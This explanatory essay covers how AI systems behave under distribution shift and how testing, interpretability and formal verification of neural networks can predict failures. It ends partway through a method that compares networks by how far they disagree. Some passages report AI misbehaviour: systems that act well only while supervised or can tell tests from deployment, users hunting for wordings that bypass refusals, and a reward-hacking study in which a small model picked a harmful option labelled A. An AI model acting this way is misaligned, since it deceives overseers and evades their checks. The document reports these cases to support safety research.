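# Interpretability and formal verification as ways to predict how AI systems behave under distribution shift

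## Why can tests not show how an AI system will behave in new situations?

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output. A training procedure adjusts the weights using examples until the outputs score well, and developers then test the network on examples they have held back. The test score is a fair guide to later performance as long as later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, but often they do not. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and the inputs it receives in use. Inputs that resemble the training or test data are *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution*.

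Many failures under distribution shift are tolerable because someone notices the mistake and retrains the system. But developers would need to know beforehand about *catastrophic behaviour*, an action so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable. Two research fields offer some hope of this: *interpretability*, which studies a network's internals to explain or predict what it does, and *formal verification*, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Both are laborious, and the case for them depends on what ordinary testing cannot show.

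### What can change

In the mildest kind of change, familiar inputs appear in different proportions. For example, a hospital that has mostly treated young patients may begin to treat more old ones, even though the training data included every kind of patient. In other cases, the inputs are new. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut collects real examples, including a collision that US investigators attributed partly to a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian outside a normal crosswalk.

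A shift can also change the relation between an input and its correct answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer in the training pictures. If the network is used before a doctor has seen the patient, a lesion without ink could still be cancerous.

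Then there is the step from testing to deployment, which is a shift even when the tasks look the same. Users bring odd requests, and some deliberately search for wordings that get round a model's refusals. Supervision changes too. A system that behaves well only while people watch it will pass every supervised test, and Plaut regards the move out of supervision as the critical shift in that case. (Some models can tell a test from real use, which makes matters worse.)

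Training on a wider range of situations helps, but it cannot cover situations that did not exist at training time. It may also leave unclear what the system should do in a new situation. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Everything the robot has seen is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

### The agent that ran past the coin

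Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this kind of ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

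The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills after the shift but pursues the wrong aim. In a capability failure, the agent gets stuck or dies. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, since a competent agent with the wrong aim can do far more damage than a confused one. Testing on more levels like those used in training could not have exposed the problem, because on those levels "get the coin" and "run right" produce the same moves and the same score.

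Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But someone has to know to vary the coin's position. Plaut and his collaborators tested whether an agent in CoinRun could instead detect unfamiliar inputs and ask for help. Several established detectors did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change.

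Training can miss a wrong goal if the situations that expose it are rare enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show how rare in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different actions. An agent that always follows the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. Training only gets within some margin ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal passes as good enough. They also prove that a different kind of training avoids this problem. An adversary keeps choosing, from a set of situations, those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that comes within ε of the best result against this adversary is within ε of optimal for every mix of situations in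 the set. The method needs an adversary that can produce situations where the two goals conflict, and a reward that stays correct in them. In experiments, it did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

Language models can fail in the same way, at least when researchers design the training data to cause it. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the correct answer was always option A. On questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.31, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still picked A. The researchers also gave one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single prompt with a choice between a harmful act and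 honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A, and never when it was B. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a more extreme case. They taught a small model to imitate a mixture of two characters, one that answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and one that does the reverse. Further training on label A alone raised accuracy under that label from 0.40 to 0.63 but lowered it to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. They present this artificial setup as an existence proof, and it does show that a model's score can rise in training while falling to zero elsewhere.

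Behaviour outside the training data is still not random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second. The researchers could predict much of this from the training history alone. This is encouraging, but the mazes had only 24 possible objects, and a language model's training history is much longer and less orderly.

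### Equal scores, different models

The CoinRun experimenters created the ambiguity deliberately, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that ambiguity also arises in ordinary training. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data.

Their simplest example uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A fast-spreading disease of short duration and a slower-spreading one of long duration can therefore fit the early data equally well, but the two fits can produce forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

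Neural networks trained identically except for the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the starting weights, can perform alike on ordinary tests but differently on new kinds of data. Fifty such copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on the usual ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. Similarly, ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras but differed on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. The training data alone cannot explain these differences, because only the seed varied between copies. Evidence about how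 one copy handles new kinds of images therefore does not carry over to another.

The effect persists in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times from the same released weights, each time with a different random seed. Word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source. They differed by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, and the seed that scored best on the training source scored worst on Common Voice. The study mainly examined gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's influence on these gaps but did not remove it.

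### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) derives the rule in this way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper with surgeons in mind, takes it from the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and warns against calling a technique safe because nobody has yet come to harm.

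A thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such tests. Even that may be far too weak for catastrophic behaviour, because a system that fails once in a million requests and handles ten million a day fails about ten times a day. If the developer wants the chance of any failure over N later uses to stay below 1%, the failure rate must be below 0.01/N, and showing this takes about 300 tests without a failure for every later use. Ordinary testing just counts failures, though special estimators for rare events can establish lower failure rates than counting can.

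All this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet. How much of the bound survives a shift? Let P(x) be the frequency of input x in testing, Q(x) its frequency in use, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. If no input becomes more than r times as common, then Q(x) ≤ r·P(x) for every x, and so

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ r · Σ P(x) f(x).

If no input is more than r times as likely in the new situation as in testing, the failure rate can rise at most r-fold. After n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in the new situation is therefore about 3r/n. With r = 100, it takes about 300 million tests with no failures to bring that bound down to one in a million.

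An input that could not have come up in testing has P(x) = 0, so no value of r satisfies the condition and testing gives no bound for such inputs. If they make up one request in a thousand, the system might fail on every one of them, however well it did in testing. The calculation is also invalid if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, because f(x) then changes too.

In practice, r is also hard to know. A prompt that almost never occurred can become common within days once somebody discovers that its wording breaks a model. And nearly every long prompt is new, so testers have to group prompts into kinds and assume that the failure rate within each kind stays constant. That assumption can be wrong. CoinRun levels look like a single kind, for example, but the failure rate can change when somebody moves the coin.

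### What past choices reveal about the next one

Counting failures uses very little of what a tester sees. The tester could also try to infer from an agent's choices what it is after and what it expects its actions to do, and so predict its choices elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on such predictions under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent has a *world model*, a formal description of its environment from which it derives the consequences of its actions, and that it takes whichever decision the model rates best. They also assume that this model is *grounded*, meaning correct about the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer cannot look inside the agent, but can measure the quantity it maximises and knows exactly how often each outcome follows each decision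 in training.

The paper's running example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at one particular level. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which keeps everyone's blood pressure at that level. The hospital needs to predict which treatment the system will choose for them.

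The training data show that patients who are naturally at that level and do well make up 40% of all patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. But nobody has seen what happens when a drug moves the 60% of patients who are not naturally at that level to it. The system's world model could predict any success rate for them, from 0% to 100%. Its estimate of overall success may therefore lie anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, two systems trained on identical data could choose opposite treatments.

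The general theorem applies the same comparison to any change that holds a variable at a known value. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case, over all world models that fit the data, is worse than the worst case of some other decision. This is easier when the new condition was more common in training. If 90% of patients had been at the drug's level, each range would have spanned only 10 points. Observations from several environments also narrow the ranges. However, if the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour lets an observer rule out any decision.

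Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If a world model is only roughly correct about training, the ranges widen somewhat. The most doubtful assumption is that the observer knows what the agent maximises, which is false in CoinRun. When it is false, weaker bounds still hold if the agent's real target is closely related to the measured one, but there are no bounds if no relationship is known.

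These results describe the worst case because they count every world model that fits the data as possible, however odd. The maze experiments, however, suggest that training heavily favours some outcomes. To make use of this, an observer would need to know which outcomes training favours, and that cannot be learned from the agent's record in one environment alone. Bellot and colleagues see their results as supporting research on designing and inferring world models, so that the observer does not have to guess.

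### Looking inside, and proving

Interpretability researchers look for the missing information in the network itself. A network has weights, which stay fixed after training, and *activations*, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. Researchers with access to the network can read all of these numbers, but none is labeled with what it represents.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. To build one, researchers collect activations on inputs where they already know the answer, such as levels with the coin on the left and levels with the coin on the right, and fit a simple rule that separates the two groups. A working probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the network's internals. In *ablation*, they remove an internal component, for instance by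 setting its activations to zero, and see how the output changes. In *patching*, they replace a component's activation with one recorded on a different input. If an activation from a coin-on-the-left level makes the agent turn left in another level, the patched component probably carries the coin's position to the decision.

Researchers can use many such interventions together to identify a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that, according to them, carries out a particular behaviour. Another difficulty is that a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has a meaning that a person can understand.

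Formal verification begins with a *specification*, a formal statement of the inputs it covers and the outputs it allows. For an image classifier, the specification might cover every picture that differs only slightly in each pixel from a given photograph, and allow only the label "stop sign". A program called a verifier then tries to prove, from the classifier's weights, that no covered picture gets any other label. Unlike a test, which checks one input, a proof covers every picture in the set, including ones nobody has thought of. Someone still has to write the specification, which is easy when it only limits pixel changes but very hard when it has to define a word like "harm".

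Langosco and colleagues also inspected the CoinRun agent, with mixed success. The agent had an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This was a warning that could be found without watching the agent miss a coin. But the critic's estimates were highest right at the end wall, which suggested that the agent would stop there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times that it reached it.

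People may want three different things from such methods: to find a failure, to predict one, or to show that none exists. One bad input is enough to find a failure, such as a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved and the agent runs past it. If a search finds no failure, the strength of the conclusion is limited by the number of inputs tested. Predicting a failure means stating beforehand what the agent will do on a described kind of input. Anyone can then check the prediction by running the agent, as the permeable wall test did for the critic. Showing that no failure exists means establishing a claim about every input in a set. Correct predictions can't establish that, however many there are, but a proof can, for the set in its specification. In CoinRun, that set might be every level of a given size with one coin, and the proof would not cover a level with two coins.

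## What does formal verification prove about a neural network?

Before a verifier can start, somebody has to turn the specification into a question with a definite answer. Let N be the network, so that N(x) is its output on input x. Let P be a condition that picks out the inputs the specification covers, and Q a condition that picks out the unsafe outputs. The query is then:

Is there an input x for which both P(x) and Q(N(x)) are true?

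A verifier may find an input that satisfies P and produces an unsafe output. Such an input is called a *counterexample*, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on it once. Otherwise, the verifier may prove that no input satisfying P produces an unsafe output. It may also return "unknown" because it ran out of time or used a method too imprecise to decide.

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if it settles every query given enough time. Soundness matters more because a false certificate is dangerous, whereas an incomplete verifier that returns "unknown" for some queries is only inconvenient.

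In the stop-sign example, P is true when every pixel is within ε of its value in the photograph, and Q is true when some other label scores at least as high as "stop sign". A proof that no counterexample exists establishes *local robustness*, which means that the label stays the same for every image within ε of that photograph.

Queries can also cover a whole class of situations. The best-known ones concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. In one query, P describes situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, and Q is true if "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score.

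### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many real networks also consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, but have far more of them. Suppose y must never exceed 2.5, so Q is true when y > 2.5.

The direct approach is to go through the cases. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Within each case, y is a simple linear formula:

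| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the specification holds.

A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it can have about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that skips most of these cases. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. This leaves only linear constraints, which the standard simplex algorithm can usually solve quickly. If these constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample, and Reluplex has ruled out many cases at once. If a solution breaks one of the links, Reluplex adjusts the values to restore that link. It splits a ReLU into its two cases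 only when repeated repairs fail.

Later exact solvers, such as Marabou, follow the same plan with better engineering. Another approach gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on) and passes the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. All these methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation avoids splitting the problem into cases. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, layer by layer. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y ≤ 2.5. For y to reach 4, both ReLUs would have to output 2, which requires x₂ to be 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Interval bound propagation cannot rule this out because it does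 not track that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂.

In a long computation, the loss of precision can compound. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each step rotates a pair of numbers, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a small input. The true values stay small forever, but the intervals computed around them eventually grow by about 20% a step.

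CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, does keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If z runs from −2 to 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Now x₂ cancels, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. (The δ formulation gives the same line if δ can take any value between 0 and 1.) The result is "unknown". The bound is still more than 2.5, so CROWN hasn't proved the property. It hasn't found a counterexample either, because its bound reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, where the real output is 2.

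Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so any of these lines can serve as a lower bound. In the example, slope 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while slope 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. The best slopes are not obvious in a deep network, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for them by gradient steps, as training does for weights. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

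### Splitting only where it helps

Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier computes a cheap bound and splits a ReLU into cases only where that bound is too weak. In the example, the linear bound of 3 is too weak, so the verifier splits the first ReLU. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, that ReLU outputs 0, and only the second one still needs a line:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

This branch is finished. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x₁ + x₂, and

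y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 ≤ 3.

That is no better than before, so the verifier splits the second ReLU in this branch. The output is 2x₁ on one side and x₁ + x₂ on the other, and neither exceeds 2. Of the three methods, only those that split can prove that y ≤ 2.5, and branch and bound does so with three cases instead of four. On a large network, one good bound can prove the property for a whole branch containing billions of cases.

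A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₂ into four equal slices, the linear bounds are 2.4 on the two outer slices and 2.3 on the two inner ones, which is also enough. Splitting works well with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but it is infeasible for a small colour image with 3,072 input values, where cutting every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many branches at once. Splitting a ReLU also restricts each branch to some of the inputs, for example those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. β-CROWN works this restriction into the linear bounds using a further set of adjustable numbers, called β. Given enough time, the verifier can settle any query about a ReLU network by splitting every ReLU.

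### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't require access to the weights and works on networks of any size, but its guarantee is weaker. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. The method replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label.

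Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that the winning label comes up with probability at least p. If the picture now changes by a total (Euclidean) distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves by d but still overlaps the old cloud. However the original classifier behaves, the winning label's share cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. The share stays above one half, and the label therefore stays the same, as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 2.3σ.

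Nobody can compute p exactly, so the verifier estimates a lower limit from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is above 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.8σ. The reasoning is similar to counting tests without a failure, but the usual objection that the samples may be unrepresentative does not apply here, because the verifier chooses the noise and draws the samples itself.

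The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier. More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. Even a radius of 1 covers only tiny changes when they are spread evenly over a whole picture. VGG16, a well-known image classifier, takes pictures made up of 150,528 numbers. If each number is on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows them all to change by only about 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

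### Proofs and rounding errors

All the calculations above used exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The order of operations can differ between a verifier and a deployed network, and even between two chips that run the same network.

Rounding can undermine a certificate in two ways. It may push a verifier's upper bound slightly below the true value, so that the verifier certifies something false. Or the bound may be correct for the ideal network, while the deployed program computes slightly different outputs. Neither matters when the margin is wide, as in the example, where the true maximum of 2 is far below 2.5. Either could matter if the margin were only a millionth.

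A verifier can fix the first problem with outward rounding, which means rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way. They also state that their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

Rounding also makes it harder to tell whether a counterexample is real. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small amount. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment.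 If the output misses the unsafe range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against a rival that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the verdict on borderline cases still depends on numerical details.

### What the tools can settle

VNN-COMP began in 2020 and gives the best picture of what verifiers can do in practice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for one benchmark (a set of related queries) can total at most six hours. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.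 Each benchmark counts equally in the total score.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first. NeuralSAT, which records impossible combinations of ReLU cases so that it doesn't explore them again, came second, followed by PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 points out of 2,400. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, about 94%. The runner-up, with 2,279 points, was Vibecheck, a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

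The figures below show how α,β-CROWN did on six of the 2026 benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
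| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. A quarter of the queries had a counterexample, so these networks break some of the rules people wrote for them.

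VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in its benchmark. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. But all 18 properties are about pixel changes to individual pictures. In some, only a single pixel may vary, and in others all 150,528 values may. The proofs don't cover a new photograph of the same object, which differs from the old one by far more than a slight change to each pixel.

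The vision transformers are much smaller but harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention that multiplies activations together, and straight lines enclose such products poorly. To make verification feasible, the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers and replaces one standard component with a simpler one. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Although each query lets every colour value change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries unsettled after 100 seconds each.

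A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200, but that result is suspect because the designers had removed nearly all the queries for which they could find a counterexample. As they point out, a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would have escaped detection. ACT also proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

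Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five adjustable inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 queries. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, and how well straight lines fit the network's operations. Memory is also a limit, because standard implementations of bound propagation have to fit all of a network's weights and line coefficients on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this limit and adapts two methods from the training of large models to spread the memory load over several GPUs.

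Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, for example by rewarding tight interval bounds. This makes the network less accurate. For one such network, trained on small pictures in ten classes, α,β-CROWN could certify 66% of the test pictures against changes of 2/255, and the network classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 35% and 57%.

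Verifiers are ordinary programs and contain bugs, so a certificate that cannot be checked independently is only as reliable as the code that issued it. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. To catch false proofs, one benchmark hides counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN one. SobolBox sometimes declares a property true without proof when an intensive search finds no violations. This earned it full marks on two benchmarks but two penalties on the image generators. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, each tool should output a proof that a separate program can check.

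### Attempts on language models

Of the competition's benchmarks, the sentence classifiers in the table come closest to language models. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The verifiers check only the small network. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings with the same meaning, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers, and asked whether every point in the box gets the right label. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, at least one point gets the wrong label. These counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. Even when every point in a box is proven to get the right label, a new rewording can fall outside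 the box, where the proof does not apply.

Long texts are harder to verify, because most verifiers work on inputs of a given length and need more computation as that length grows. Xie and Alanwar studied models such as Mamba, which read one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In some of these models, each memory value is only ever multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so intervals lose no precision between steps beyond what they lose within each step. Xie and Alanwar could therefore issue certificates that hold however many times a slightly altered passage is repeated before a document. On one task, small models trained for such certificates kept more than 80% accuracy, while Mamba, trained with the same objective, fell below 78% in two of three runs.

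Restricting the claim can also make the problem finite. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the circuit that carries out one task in a transformer and uses a solver to check statements about it, such as whether the circuit computes the same function as a simpler description. The statements cover only a finite list of task inputs and the tokens chosen as possible answers.

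In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, mainly using its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. They let every number that represents a prompt's tokens vary slightly and computed which internal and final results stay the same. They believe this is the first input-to-output check of a model this size. The bounds for the first layer are fully proved. For deeper layers, the method approximates the network by a linear function and must bound the approximation error. A provable bound exists, but the researchers used a tighter one, which they estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. The end-to-end results are therefore not fully proved, although there is good evidence for them, since searches found no counterexample in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. On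 a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified only 41% of cases, although searches suggested that up to 91% might hold, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

The neighbourhoods are also very small. At the sizes the researchers mostly used, each number could move by only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The original prompt is the only text a user could type that lies within such a neighbourhood, so even a complete proof would cover no other prompt.

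## Can a proof cover inputs unlike the training data?

A test result depends on how often each kind of input comes up, but a certificate does not. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network is safe on every input in a region R. Whatever mix of inputs the network then receives,

failure rate ≤ share of inputs that fall outside R.

This bound does not refer to the training data, so R may contain inputs that could never have come up in testing. The difficulty is now choosing R. Someone has to describe the inputs that will occur in use and specify which outputs are acceptable for each.

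Describing the inputs is easy for ACAS Xu, because each of its five inputs is a physical quantity and a new situation is a new set of ranges. It is much harder for images. A proof usually covers a small box around a known photograph, which contains every picture made by changing each pixel by up to a small amount. This excludes almost every natural change. Fog, for example, changes most pixels by a large amount. Widening the box to include the foggy picture does not work, because boxes around different photographs then overlap. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each pixel may change by 0.5, the boxes around a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both contain the same uniform grey picture. No classifier can be correct throughout both boxes, because it would have to give that picture two different labels.

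Verifiers can also handle geometric changes to a picture, because a simple formula describes them. No such formula exists for changes in weather or camera, so *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes using a trained image generator to define the region of inputs the proof covers. New objects cause a different problem, because a classifier with labels only for traffic signs has no correct label for a horse, and so no proof can show that its answer is correct.

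### Agreement as a stand-in for the right answer

In many control tasks, the region of inputs is easy to specify but the right output is not. In Cartpole, a standard exercise, a network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The network's inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Describing a longer platform only requires widening the range of positions, but nobody has a list of the right push for every combination of inputs.

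Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, suggested using agreement between networks instead. Their premise, which they call the Karenina hypothesis after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, is that successful networks are all alike, while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. They added experiments in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024).

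The method starts with several networks that differ only in their random seed and all do well on familiar inputs. For each pair, a verifier uses binary search to find the largest disagreement between their outputs over the new domain. If the outputs can differ by at most 20, the verifier first checks whether any input in the domain makes them differ by 10 or more. If so, it tries 15 next, and if not, it tries 5. Each "no" proves that the two networks differ by less than the tested amount on every input in the domain. The search continues until it has narrowed the largest disagreement, αᵢⱼ for networks i and j, to the desired precision.

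With k networks, the disagreement score of network i is its average over all the others:

DSᵢ = (1/(k − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼ.

The method discards the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

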